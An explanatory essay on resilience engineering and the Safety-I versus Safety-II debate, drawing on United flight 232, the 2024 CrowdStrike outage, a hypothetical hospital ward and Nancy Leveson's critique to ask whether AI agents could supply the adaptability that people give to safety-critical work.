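# Human adaptability in resilience engineering, and whether AI agents supply it

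## What resilience engineering studies, and why AI agents raise the question

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how systems cope with surprise, and how they build or lose the ability to do so. A system usually means people together with their machines and organisation, such as a flight crew and its aircraft, a hospital ward, or the engineers who keep a website running. Researchers in the field start from the observation that plans and safeguards leave gaps, and that people fill many of those gaps by changing how they work. AI agents can now take over some of these people's jobs, which raises the question of how much of its ability to cope a system loses when agents replace people, and whether the agents bring any of their own.

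United Airlines flight 232 is a well-documented example of such a gap. On 19 July 1989 the aircraft, a DC-10, was cruising at 37,000 feet with the autopilot on when a disk in its tail engine burst. The damage drained all three hydraulic systems, without which a DC-10's pilots cannot move any of the surfaces that steer it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too remote to need a procedure. Crews practised losing no more than two of the three systems.

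The first officer found that he could not control the aircraft, which was rolling into a descending right turn. The captain, Al Haynes, took over, got no response either, and reduced thrust on the left engine. The wings came level. From then on the crew steered with the two remaining engines. More thrust on one side swung the nose, which made the aircraft roll and so turn. An off-duty instructor travelling in first class came forward to work the throttles, using both hands because the engines needed different settings. The aircraft also pitched up and down about once a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so he had to make each correction well before he needed its effect. Haynes told reporters afterwards that the crew "made it up as we went along" (Los Angeles Times, *Crew Improvised, Pilot of Jetliner That Crashed Says*, 1989).

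The crew reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft turned over and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, and another died a month later. The NTSB in effect considered this a recovery. It had other DC-10 pilots fly the same failure in a simulator, found that they could not be taught to land safely, and judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations." Improvising can go worse. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* describes a Japan Airlines 747 that lost all its hydraulics in 1985. Its crew also tried to steer by engine thrust, and hit a mountain. People also contributed to the failure at Sioux City. The engine disk had a crack about half an inch long when the airline last inspected it, 760 flights earlier, and the FAA holds that a proper inspection should have found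 it.

Nobody knows what would have happened if an AI agent had held the job, but the flight helps to divide the question into parts. The 1989 autopilot was useless because it controlled the aircraft by moving surfaces that no longer worked. But a machine can do what the crew did with the throttles. Ed Kolano, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that NASA began studying the problem only months after the crash, and that its engine control system later made hands-off landings. NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft* dates the first landing of a transport aircraft on engine power alone to 29 August 1995. This was a planned test on an undamaged aircraft, so it is not a fair comparison with flight 232. Still, a computer managed a task that the NTSB had found virtually impossible to train people to do. It could do so because engineers had spent years working on the problem after the accident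 revealed it.

The crew did not have those years. In the first minutes they had to recognize that no checklist applied and find another way to steer. An AI agent might have managed this, since textbooks on flight explain that uneven thrust turns an aircraft. Or it might have kept working through the engine shutdown checklist. Either way, it would have needed authority to move the throttles and someone to walk back and look at the wings, as the off-duty instructor did.

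### Where the field came from

The field grew out of work on nuclear control rooms. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and existing theories of safety could not explain how trained operators had become so confused about the state of the plant. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Anomaly Response*, call the accident a "fundamental surprise" that prompted international efforts to re-examine how operator teams handle emergencies and to rebuild their control rooms around digital displays.

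As part of that work, a team of researchers spent time in the year after the accident watching operators handle simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. According to Woods and Hollnagel, the observers noticed that one operator would walk over to the reactor displays at moments when they could see no reason for it. When they asked what had prompted him, the operators could give only vague answers. If operators cannot describe a skill, the manual will not include it, and anyone who builds a replacement for them from the manual will leave it out.

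Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named this research cognitive systems engineering in a 1983 paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted in 1999). Earlier studies of people and machines had worked mostly at the physical and physiological level. Hollnagel and Woods instead studied the "joint cognitive system", people and technology doing mental work together, and asked how the whole system keeps control of a situation. The experts on an anniversary panel, *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I* (2023), say the discipline "arguably" began with that paper.

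Resilience engineering came out of it about twenty years later. In the preface to *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel traces the term to a talk Woods gave in 2000 for NASA, which had lost several exploration missions and was considering how to manage risky ones better. Woods also advised the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia. In October 2004 fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, to work the idea out, and in 2006 Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the founding volume, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. Hollnagel later made a related argument, known as Safety-II, that work goes right mainly because people keep adjusting it.

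The field has since spread to hospitals, air traffic control, shipping and software operations, but its evidence has not kept up. *Resilience Engineering* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's first twenty years by researchers who work in it, finds that most studies rest on particular cases, that the methods examine past events, and that the community depends heavily on a few prominent people and seldom criticises itself. Case studies are good at showing how an adaptation worked but poor at showing how often people's adaptations work. The argument for keeping people in a job needs both kinds of evidence.

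### Robustness, adaptability and work as people do it

Even specialists use "resilience" in several senses. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts them into four: rebounding from a shock, withstanding it (robustness), stretching when surprise pushes a system past its limits (which Woods calls graceful extensibility), and staying adaptable over the long run. The distinction between robustness and adaptability matters most for comparing people with AI agents.

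On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. TechSpot reports that it brought down hundreds of PCs and more than 100 servers at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia. The firm had encrypted its machines with Microsoft's BitLocker, which keeps a thief from reading the disk. To repair each machine, staff had to follow several steps and type in that machine's own 48-character recovery key.

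Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that somebody foresaw and designed for. The encryption made the office robust against theft, and the recovery keys made it robust against the occasional machine that would not unlock. Both measures still worked in July 2024, but nobody had designed for hundreds of machines needing their keys on the same day, and the encryption became the main obstacle to the repair. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "brittleness" for the sudden collapse in performance that can follow when events pass the limits a system was built for. The remedy is adaptability, which means changing how the work gets done. Rob Woltz, a senior systems engineer at the firm, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while it starts up. He bought one at an office supply store and used it to enter the keys, and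 the firm was running again within a few hours.

Researchers distinguish *work-as-imagined*, the work that procedures and designers describe, from *work-as-done*, the work that people carry out. In the office, the work-as-imagined was typing a key into a machine, but the technician scanned barcodes instead. Other gaps between the two can be harder to see or less welcome. People skip steps to save time as well as to keep work going when something goes wrong, and it can be hard to tell from a distance which they are doing.

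*Adaptive capacity* is the potential, present before a disruption, to change how one works to handle it. Before that Friday, the firm's adaptive capacity included an odd fact an engineer remembered, his freedom to leave the building and spend some money, and a shop within reach. No recovery plan would have listed these things. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods stresses that an organisation has to build such capacity in advance, because building it during a crisis is much harder. He also argues that people who quietly compensate for a brittle system hide its brittleness from everyone else. Managers who see the machines running may then cut the slack that kept them running.

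The University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) describes a quite different response to the same outage. A team there started crashed computers from a USB stick and rewrote a part of the startup settings that BitLocker does not check. The machines then started in safe mode without a recovery key and received CrowdStrike's fix, and their data stayed encrypted throughout. The outage therefore led to at least two workable methods that no plan contained. These examples are limited evidence, because reporters write about improvisations that worked, such as the barcode scanner, and not about those that failed.

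### How an AI agent differs from an autopilot

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. At each step, the model reads the goal and the information gathered so far, then picks an action, such as running a command, searching a document or writing to a colleague. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or stops without finishing it.

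An autopilot also runs in a loop, but its designers fixed in advance what it measures and how it responds. Automatic throttles compare the plane's speed with a target, which on flight 232 was 270 knots, and adjust the engines to close the difference. They cannot switch to a new goal, such as turning left, because their engineers did not design them to steer with the engines. NASA's later system could steer with thrust, but only because engineers had written the rules for it.

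Training gives an AI agent general tendencies and a great deal of knowledge, which it applies even to situations its makers never considered. Because nobody writes a rule for each situation, the agent might adapt where an autopilot cannot, but its makers cannot predict exactly what it will do.

The difference changes an old division of labour. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the "classic" approach to automating a plant, in which the machine does the routine work and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that this could worsen the problems with human operators that designers had hoped to remove. But it still left a person to handle surprises, whereas an employer who gives a whole job to an AI agent leaves the agent to handle them too.

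As of late 2026, AI agents write and repair software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. How they cope when the work goes wrong is less clear. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai and Ding (2026) subjected agents to accumulating technical, human and operational disruptions. They found that the agents moved from recovering by themselves towards depending on people. The agents also reframed their tasks and coordinated more widely with others.

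### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about people and agents often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Flight 232 and the barcode scanner show that people sometimes supply the recovery, but two examples can't show whether people supply most recoveries or whether most come from backup systems, good design or luck. A fair count must also include the trouble people cause, such as the crack that the airline's inspectors missed.

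Replacing people need not remove that supply of adaptive capacity if enough of it remains elsewhere in the organisation, with designers, maintenance staff or colleagues on call. On flight 232, help from outside the aircraft was of little use because the airline's maintenance centre had no useful guidance, and a suggestion to consider diverting to Lincoln, Nebraska, reached the crew too late. During the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, the Adelaide method was on LinkedIn by the next day for anyone to use. Distant help is more useful when there are hours to spare, so the effect of replacing people probably depends on the kind of work.

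The question is whether AI agents supply an equivalent to human adaptability. An agent could get the same results by quite different means, as NASA's computer did with the throttles. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, propose that structural safeguards should set the limits within which AI operates, and that people and institutions should adapt when conditions change. That arrangement makes sense if agents adapt badly, but it may be wasteful if they adapt well. Few studies compare agents with people directly. As late as December 2025, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), a study of how groups keep cooperating under disruption, found no consistent benchmark comparing language models with people on that ability.

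## The Safety-II argument that people's adjustments make work succeed

Hollnagel made the case for Safety-II in hospitals with Robert Wears, an emergency physician, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, who studies health systems. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), they found improvement "glacially slow" fifteen years after the American report *To Err is Human* had drawn attention to patient safety. They partly blamed an idea of safety that hospitals had borrowed from industry.

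Safety-I defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. A manager who holds this view looks for the component that failed, whether a device, a procedure or a person, then repairs it, removes it or puts a barrier around it. To this manager, people look like the most troublesome component because they vary the most. Safety-II defines safety as a state in which as many things as possible go right under varying conditions. On this view, a hospital needs its staff to vary how they work. *Performance variability* means differences in how people do the same work from one occasion to the next, including changes they make on purpose.

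### The argument in six steps

1. Nobody can specify the work completely. A hospital changes before anyone can finish describing it, and nobody fully knows how all of it functions. Hollnagel and colleagues call such a system *intractable*.
2. Time, information, staff and materials run short.
3. People therefore adjust what they do to the conditions they find, including what their colleagues are doing or will probably do next.
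4. The adjustments are approximate, because the same shortages that make them necessary leave no time to get them exactly right.
5. They are nearly always good enough. Now and then several of them combine in a way that nobody expected, and the result is harm.
6. Success and failure therefore have the same source, and a manager who removes the variability to get rid of the failures will lose successes too.

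The number of written rules in a modern hospital supports the argument's first step. Hollnagel (2017), in slides for a health-care audience, cites a count of about 75 guidelines and policies that bear on emergency surgery for one broken hip. The 2015 paper mentions public health systems with over 2,000 policies technically in force. Staff who tried to apply all of them all the time would bring work to a halt.

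The first four steps are hard to dispute for an emergency department, which cannot send its patients home because conditions are bad. The hospital paper acknowledges that they apply less well elsewhere. It classes aviation, mining and manufacturing as "tractable and well-engineered", with little need for adjustment, and points out that an airline can cancel a flight. Yet it drew on EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 paper for Europe's air traffic managers, which calls air traffic management intractable and bases the same argument on that claim. The two statements may be compatible, since controlling traffic is only one part of aviation. But deciding whether a system is tractable (known principles, a simple description, slow change) takes a lot of judgement, and the argument for keeping people in a job is much stronger if the job is intractable.

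The sixth step can mean two things. The modest version is that the same kinds of adjustment come before good and bad outcomes, so an investigator has to know how the work normally goes. The bolder version is that failures and successes have the same kinds of causes. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, leans towards the bolder version where he contrasts his principle with the "hypothesis of different causes". But he and his co-authors also grant that some harm comes from plain failures and malfunctions. The cracked engine disk on flight 232 was one of these. The modest version is easier to defend, and it is enough to support most of what they recommend.

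### The two assumptions that Safety-II rejects

Hollnagel and colleagues trace Safety-I to two assumptions. The first is that an investigator can understand a system by taking it apart. This works for a CT scanner, because engineers assembled it from components and can test each one separately. Safety-I applies the same method to a hospital, dividing it into departments, roles and tasks, and dividing an accident into events on a timeline. Hollnagel and colleagues object that a hospital has no such natural components. What a nurse does at six o'clock depends on what the kitchen, the doctors and the patients are doing, so an investigator who examines only her task will miss most of the reasons for what she does.

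The second assumption is that each part either works or fails, which the paper calls *bimodality*. This is true of a light bulb, but a nurse doing a medication round works more carefully on a quiet day and faster on a bad one, and no line separates a working nurse from a broken one. The paper's glossary goes too far when it describes human performance as "never failing completely". The paper itself mentions a man whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg, and it would be odd to call that a variation in quality. Its better point is that before such an event, the people involved are often working much as they do on any other day.

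Proponents of Safety-II think both assumptions were reasonable enough in the 1970s, when industrial systems were simpler and depended less on each other. Nancy Leveson, who co-edited the founding volume with Hollnagel, rejects this entire account of how safety engineers think.

### What studying only the failures leaves out

Hollnagel and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. The figure is only an illustration. In hospitals, they say, things go wrong for between a few per cent and 10 per cent of inpatients, depending on how one counts. In the imagined case, the one failure gets an investigation, a report to the regulator, an entry in a database and perhaps a conference paper, while the 9,999 successes get almost no attention. Because of this focus on failures, safety specialists study safety mainly where it was missing. A perfectly safe hospital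 would also have nothing to measure, so its managers could not show that their efforts had worked.

In his 2010 slides, *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel says that investigators commonly hold people responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of failures, and asks whether people are also responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of the 9,999 successes.

An invented example shows why the missing cases matter. Suppose nurses carry out a task a million times and it goes wrong 100 times. Investigators who study only the failures find that the nurse took a particular shortcut in 80 of them, and they might blame the shortcut. But observation of ordinary work shows that nurses also took it in 80 per cent of the successes. They therefore took the shortcut 800,000 times, with 80 failures, and did without it 200,000 times, with 20 failures. The task fails once in 10,000 either way, so on these figures a ban would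 slow the nurses down and prevent no failures.

But the observers might instead find the shortcut in only 10 per cent of the successes. The task would then fail about once in 1,250 times with the shortcut and once in 45,000 times without it, and a ban would look sensible. The investigators could not have told these two situations apart by studying only the 100 failures, however carefully. This is a good argument for looking at ordinary work, but not for assuming that workers' adjustments help, since the successes may show that an adjustment is dangerous.

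The 9,999 successes also do not show that adjustments produced them, since some patients would have recovered anyway. Hollnagel and colleagues say things go right because people adjust, but they do not estimate how many of the successes this explains. Most attempts to measure this come from aviation.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel calls the choice behind most adjustments the *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off*, the subject of his book *The ETTO Principle*. People have to divide limited time and effort between preparing an action and carrying it out. In *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, Hounsgaard (2018) describes a thorough person as one who acts only when confident that the action will work and cause no unwanted effects, and an efficient person as one who uses no more time and effort than an acceptable result requires. Employers generally expect people to be both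 at once, but too much preparation may leave no time to act, and too little may lead to the wrong action.

Hounsgaard, who works on patient safety in Denmark, uses a list of 17 rules of thumb people follow to save time. They include "It looks fine", "It normally works" and "We always do it in this way here". Two others are risky together, because one person may skip a check thinking a colleague will do it later, while the colleague skips it thinking somebody has already done it.

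In air traffic control, for example, controllers routinely listen for mistakes as pilots repeat instructions back to them. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a white paper on air traffic management, points out that controllers know roughly what they are about to hear. Since the pilot is nearly always right, they can listen with part of their attention and watch their displays with the rest. After an accident, an investigator may call this "expectation bias", but without the expectation a controller could hardly do the job at an acceptable pace.

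The trade-off also applies over time. A team can work fast today if somebody was thorough earlier, by training people or preparing equipment. Hollnagel and colleagues warn that if managers treat this preparation as unproductive time, their staff will later be unable to work efficiently either.

The trade-off explains past events better than it predicts future ones. Once a patient has come to harm, it is easy to say that somebody was too efficient, but the principle doesn't specify how much checking would have been enough. Hounsgaard says the rules have helped her find the steps in a workflow where people must be thorough, which is encouraging, though it is one practitioner's experience.

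### How ordinary adjustments combine into an accident

A hypothetical hospital ward has eight diabetic patients who need fast-acting insulin with their evening meal. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a patient who has an injection and then doesn't eat can become confused or lose consciousness. The ward's rule is that nurses inject each patient when the meal tray arrives, which three nurses can manage.

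On Monday one of the three nurses is off sick. The other two start the injections ten minutes early, because the trays always come at six. The trays do come at six, everyone eats, and the nurses finish in time to look after the rest of the ward. If they had followed the rule, some patients would have finished eating before they got their insulin, and other work would have been delayed.

On Thursday they are short again and do the same thing. But the kitchen is short-staffed too, so its only porter waits to take two wards' meals up in one trip and arrives 25 minutes late. The X-ray department has an unexpected gap and sends for one of the patients early, to spare her a wait that night. She has had her insulin but no food, and nobody around her in the corridor knows either fact. Her blood sugar drops and she collapses.

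On Thursday the nurses did only what they had done on Monday. The porter and the X-ray staff also made sensible changes that would be harmless on most days. If any one of the three had kept to the usual timing, the patient would probably have been fine.

Hollnagel calls this kind of accident *functional resonance*, by analogy with physics, where small pushes at the right moments can build up a large swing. The pushes here are small, everyday variations in *functions*, his word for the things that somebody or something has to do for the work to succeed, such as serving the meals. One function's result becomes a condition for others. It can come early, on time, late or not at all, and it can be more or less precise. On the ward, the injections and the X-ray were early and the meals were late, so a short wait for food became a long one.

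Variations can also cancel each other out. Suppose a care assistant hands out juice and biscuits whenever the trays are late. A delay in the kitchen then does no harm, the evening looks like any other, and probably nobody records that the snack prevented an accident.

The events on the ward merely coincided, so "resonance" is a looser term here than in physics, where the pushes have to come at a particular frequency. Hollnagel also calls such outcomes "non-causal", which is misleading for this example because the causes are easy to list. The useful part of the idea seems to be that no single cause was a fault large enough to explain the accident. He admits that the method is more qualitative than quantitative, since there is no accepted way to measure variability. An analyst can use it to find combinations that might do harm but not to calculate how often they will occur.

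Hounsgaard describes a real chain of this kind. A general practitioner in Denmark is supposed to read the full results of CT scans for patients with suspected cancer, but he reads only the headings, which saves time for other patients. He expects the heading to include anything that needs action, but the hospital's staff put only the main finding about the suspected cancer there and leave out incidental findings (other problems that show up on the scan). The patient may then go to a spine centre, where the physicians are supposed to look at the scan before admission. They normally look only at the referral and the patient's age, because they have a target to assess every referral on the day it arrives. Another reason, they told Hounsgaard, is that the hospital and the general practitioner have already checked the scan.

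An incidental finding can therefore get past all three without anyone acting on it. Hounsgaard does not report that a patient came to harm, so the example shows only how harm could happen. It also complicates the Safety-II account a little. The general practitioner and the spine centre took shortcuts, but the hospital's staff followed their agreed procedure in leaving incidental findings out of the heading, so stricter compliance on their part would not have helped.

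### The four abilities

If nobody can fully specify the work in advance, an organisation needs a way to handle what the specification leaves out. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) says this takes four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. He treats them as abilities of the organisation, so one person need not have all four. Anyone who replaces people has to ask which of these abilities those people supplied.

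Anticipating means thinking about changes beyond the present job, such as new technology, new laws or a shift in what patients need. If the hospital is planning to move its kitchen to another site, for example, somebody should ask how the move will affect the timing of meals. Hollnagel says anticipating requires a model of how the organisation and its surroundings work, and a willingness to take risks on an uncertain future. He thinks very few organisations make a serious effort to do it.

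Monitoring means watching one's own work and its surroundings for signs that come before trouble. A nurse who watched only her own medication list could not have foreseen Thursday's problem. The number of cooks on duty at three o'clock is a useful sign for the ward, but last month's count of collapsed patients arrives too late to help. To choose good signs, people need to understand how the work fits together. Otherwise they tend to pick measures that only happen to move with the outcome.

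Responding is the most demanding in the moment. Somebody has to detect that something has happened, recognise what it is, judge that it matters, know what to do and when, and have the means to do it. When the trays are late, this requires an assistant who knows what insulin does, a cupboard with juice in it and permission to hand the juice out. Hollnagel would also ask how many kinds of event the ward is ready for, and how long it can keep up a response.

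Learning means that behaviour changes because of what happened, so collecting accident reports in a database is not enough. Hollnagel says people need frequent chances to learn from similar events, and some way to confirm that they have learned the right thing. Serious accidents are too rare to provide this, which is another reason to study everyday work. The spine centre shows how an organisation can miss even a frequent event. Six physicians were filling in a form with two categories, urgent and normal, and some had begun writing "urgent +", "urgent ++" or "urgent +++". According to Hounsgaard, each believed that the others used only the two official categories, and they had never discussed it. The centre had therefore learned nothing from these adjustments.

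Hollnagel does not prescribe a balance between the four abilities. A fire brigade depends mostly on responding, while a sales organisation may need to anticipate as much as it responds. He suggests rating each ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing", with detailed questions to help. The ratings are judgements by people who know the organisation, so they may be more useful for finding weak spots than for comparing one hospital with another.

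He also claims that a resilient organisation must be safe, because a thing cannot go right and wrong at the same time. This is less obvious than it sounds. On Thursday, the nurses could have recorded a success for finishing their round, and the X-ray department for filling its gap, while the patient was collapsing.

### What this implies for automation

Hollnagel has applied the argument to automation. Darby (2014), in *Right Flight*, a review of Hollnagel's book on Safety-I and Safety-II, quotes his account of how people came to look like the weak link in safety after Three Mile Island. Replacing people with automation and making them follow procedures strictly then seemed the "obvious" remedies. Both reduce variability, so if the six steps are right, both can prevent successes as well as errors.

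If the ward's managers had strictly enforced the rule against early injections, the patient would not have collapsed on Thursday, but they would also have lost what the nurses achieved on Monday and on every other short-staffed evening when the trays came on time. Whether the rule is worth enforcing depends on how often the trays are late, how badly patients suffer when they are, and what else the nurses do with the time. Enforcing it may well be worthwhile. Hollnagel and colleagues write that constraining variability will "inevitably" get in the way of good outcomes, but they don't estimate how much, and for a dangerous drug the loss may be small. *Systems Thinking for Safety* is more careful, accepting that constraints keep a system stable but warning that they often restrict necessary variability as well as the unwanted kind. Staff may then work around the constraints in ways that managers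 can't see from a distance.

Hollnagel and colleagues argue that a machine can replace people only while its surroundings stay as its designers specified. Conditions in a hospital change, so people have to make up for what the machine can't handle. EUROCONTROL's paper notes the irony that people end up adjusting their work to suit the machines. A device that gave the ward's injections at ten to six every evening, for example, would work when the meal trays came on time but do harm when they were late, unless a person nearby noticed the delay or an engineer had thought to connect the device to the kitchen.

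According to Darby, Hollnagel thinks people contribute by finding ways around design flaws, recognising what a situation really demands, interpreting procedures to fit it, and stepping in when something is about to go wrong. An employer who removes the people has to get these four things from somewhere else.

However, the argument assumes a machine that follows rules its designers wrote. Gordon Baxter, in a textbook chapter on resilience engineering, writes that a machine can trade thoroughness for efficiency only if its designers have built in the trade-off, and that it then follows an algorithm where a person would use a rule of thumb. That describes an autopilot better than an AI agent, which may read a whole document or skim it without a written rule for choosing. Hollnagel's 2018 handbook puts an "intelligent" assistant in the same class as a washing machine, and by default treats everything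 in that class as stable. But he allows for exceptions, such as software so complicated that nobody really knows how it functions, and AI agents seem to fit that description.

An AI agent would bring its own variability to the work, which might be useful or harmful, so the Safety-II argument does not show that an agent would remove variability. According to the handbook, people's adjustments usually fit together because people behave with some regularity, and in a stable workplace colleagues get used to each other's habits. The nurses, for example, could start early because they knew how the kitchen worked. This suggests that an agent, like a new nurse, could disrupt these arrangements if it takes different shortcuts from the nurse it replaced, at least until its colleagues learn what to expect.

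### Combining Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and recommend that hospitals combine them. They say most adverse events are simple, or that staff can treat them as simple without serious consequences, and for these it still makes sense to find the cause and fix it. They want Safety-II for a "growing number" of cases where this does not work, but they do not say how large that number is.

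The CT scan example shows how Safety-I and Safety-II can work together. Hounsgaard used a Safety-II method to find the gap, asking people how they normally worked and why. An ordinary Safety-I repair could then close it, for instance by putting incidental findings in the heading.

Some American hospitals have tried such combinations. Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane (2024), in *Application of Safety-II Principles*, describe a New York hospital system that uses accident investigation methods to study good outcomes as well as bad ones. At Inova Health System, where two of the three have introduced the practice, 15 to 20 people from different disciplines meet for three hours to review how a process really works, sometimes without any incident to prompt it. At the University of Pennsylvania, staff around the operating theatre each named one thing they did to keep patients safe. Participants said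 this had changed how they worked, which is weaker evidence than a fall in the number of patients harmed. Venkatesan and colleagues add that many regulators still ask mainly about what goes wrong.

A combination also seems the sensible approach to automation. A fixed rule or a machine may do better than a person whose actions vary when conditions are stable, but somebody or something has to be free to adjust when they aren't. An employer who wanted to automate the ward's evening round would first need to watch it on several evenings, including some short-staffed ones, because the early injections and the juice would not be in the manual.

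## The systems-engineering objection to Safety-II

Leveson, one of the three editors of resilience engineering's founding volume, thinks Safety-II is a mistake. Her paper *Safety-III*, which is mainly about health care, adds two columns to Hollnagel's table comparing Safety-I with Safety-II, one for what safety engineers already do and one for what she wants them to do next. She teaches aeronautics at MIT and regards a hospital as an engineered system much like air transport, because people designed its procedures, staffing and records. She expects more from redesigning these than from studying how staff manage when nothing goes wrong.

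### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Hollnagel's Safety-I manager mostly waits for a failure and then repairs or removes whatever caused it. Leveson replies that this has never been the prevailing approach in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments before an infection occurs. Engineers look for *hazards*, system states that can lead to a loss, before they build anything. In *Safety III*, an earlier version of the argument, Leveson (2020) found little or no resemblance between Safety-I and the last 70 years of safety engineering.

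People who study hospitals recognise more of Hollnagel's picture of traditional safety work. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, grant that the label may lump together many schools of thought, but describe traditional patient safety work as often reactive and focused on failure. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, write that patient safety developed around linear models of error and compliance. Mark Sujan is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

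*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) reports on a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. Their common tasks included checking compliance, auditing behaviour and investigating accidents, which all sound like Safety-I, but also assessing workplace risks before anything goes wrong.

Leveson concedes some of this herself. She says standard safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of failures, which is one of Hollnagel's main complaints, and that the least successful fields have concentrated on workers' behaviour. Her objection therefore shows that Safety-I is inaccurate as a history of engineering, but it doesn't answer everything Hollnagel was criticising. It also doesn't refute his main claim, because people's adjustments could be keeping hospitals safe whether or not he described engineers fairly.

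### What counts as going right

Hollnagel writes that it should matter more that things go right than that they do not go wrong. Leveson applies this claim to a chemical plant. If "going right" means producing the day's quota of chemicals and "going wrong" means polluting the surroundings, the claim ranks meeting the quota above avoiding pollution, and a plant could easily increase both production and pollution. If "going right" means only that no adverse event happens, the claim ranks the absence of adverse events above itself.

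The example is a little unfair, because in a fuller definition Hollnagel wants the number of "intended and acceptable outcomes" to be as high as possible, and a day's production that poisons a river is presumably not acceptable. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) quotes this definition, even though it criticizes Safety-II more harshly.

But the fuller definition has its own problem, because it relies on the number of acceptable outcomes, which can rise even when losses do too. Suppose the plant makes 100 batches a month and one causes a leak. If the managers speed up production to 150 batches and two cause leaks, the number of acceptable batches rises from 99 to 148, but the number of leaks doubles. The share of acceptable batches is a better measure, since it falls from 99 per cent to 98.7 per cent, but a spill on the factory floor lowers it as much as a poisoned river does. To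 correct this, somebody has to list the losses that matter and judge how bad each one is. That is close to Leveson's own definition of safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, raise a similar problem using the example of a car that pulls to one side. The car still arrives if the driver keeps correcting the steering, and they ask whether this should count as a success. They also point out that a company could put up a better building while injuring more of its workers. Leveson's objection succeeds here, because more things going right need not mean fewer losses, and an organisation that wants to measure its safety must say what it is trying to prevent.

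### What a run of successes can teach

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one a massive overdose. Leveson attributes the overdose to a design flaw combined with changes over time in how the operator used the machine. The earlier successful treatments had revealed nothing about the flaw.

Such a record proves little. A machine that randomly harms one patient in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of getting through its first 300 treatments without harming anyone. That figure also assumes that people keep using the machine in the same way. If the operators change their habits, the record only covers their old way of working.

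Leveson draws on Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who suggested that people looking for efficiency tend to drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They usually cannot see the boundary, and crossing it does not always cause an accident. When nothing happens, they conclude that what they did was safe. The nurses in the insulin example could have concluded on Monday that starting ten minutes early was fine, without learning what would happen when the trays were 25 minutes late.

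This is a strong argument against judging a practice by its results alone. But Leveson goes further and says she "cannot imagine" why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know that. One of her own cases suggests a reason. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation, and the patient had a bad outcome. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse's usual conversation before surgery did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. The same thing happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

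To explain the omission, the investigators had to find out how the nurse normally worked and why that had been safe until then. This is very close to what Hollnagel recommends, and differs mainly in starting with a loss.

Studying only failures also has a weakness, as the example of the nurses' shortcut showed, because it leaves out information about ordinary work. Ale and colleagues call this the "denominator problem" and found the missing information very difficult to collect. As a partial answer, Provan and colleagues suggest concentrating on occasions when a surprise forced people to change their plans and they succeeded. These occasions should be more informative than ordinary successes because people were closer to their limits, although some of the successes will just have been luck.

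### How trust in coping can weaken prevention

If engineers expect an intelligent person to step in before it is too late, they have less reason to work out in advance what could go wrong. Ale and colleagues think this is an unfortunate side effect of resilience engineering. Relying on people also often looks cheaper in the short term than analysis and protective hardware. When engineers skip the analysis, events it would have found come as surprises. People can also correct an error only after somebody has made it, and some errors kill people before anyone can correct them. Ale and colleagues find this "culture of coping" in electricity supply and water quality control, among other places.

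Critics of Safety-II use the Tenerife disaster of 1977, in which two airliners collided on a runway, to show how coping with difficult conditions can lead to an accident. Airlines considered it normal to divert aircraft to small airfields and to pair captains and co-pilots with very different amounts of experience. Crews also took off in poor visibility and dealt with controllers who had limited English. Each of these practices helped keep flights moving, and together they contributed to the collision.

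Ale and colleagues do not measure how often engineers skip an analysis because they trust the operators, so their warning rests on a plausible mechanism and some examples. Resilience engineers would accept much of the warning, since Woods himself says that people's coping can hide a system's brittleness. Ale and colleagues accept that people often have to bend rules, but when staff must break a rule to keep a system running, Ale and colleagues want somebody to decide whether to change the design, change the rule or enforce it. This seems good advice whichever side is right about Safety-II.

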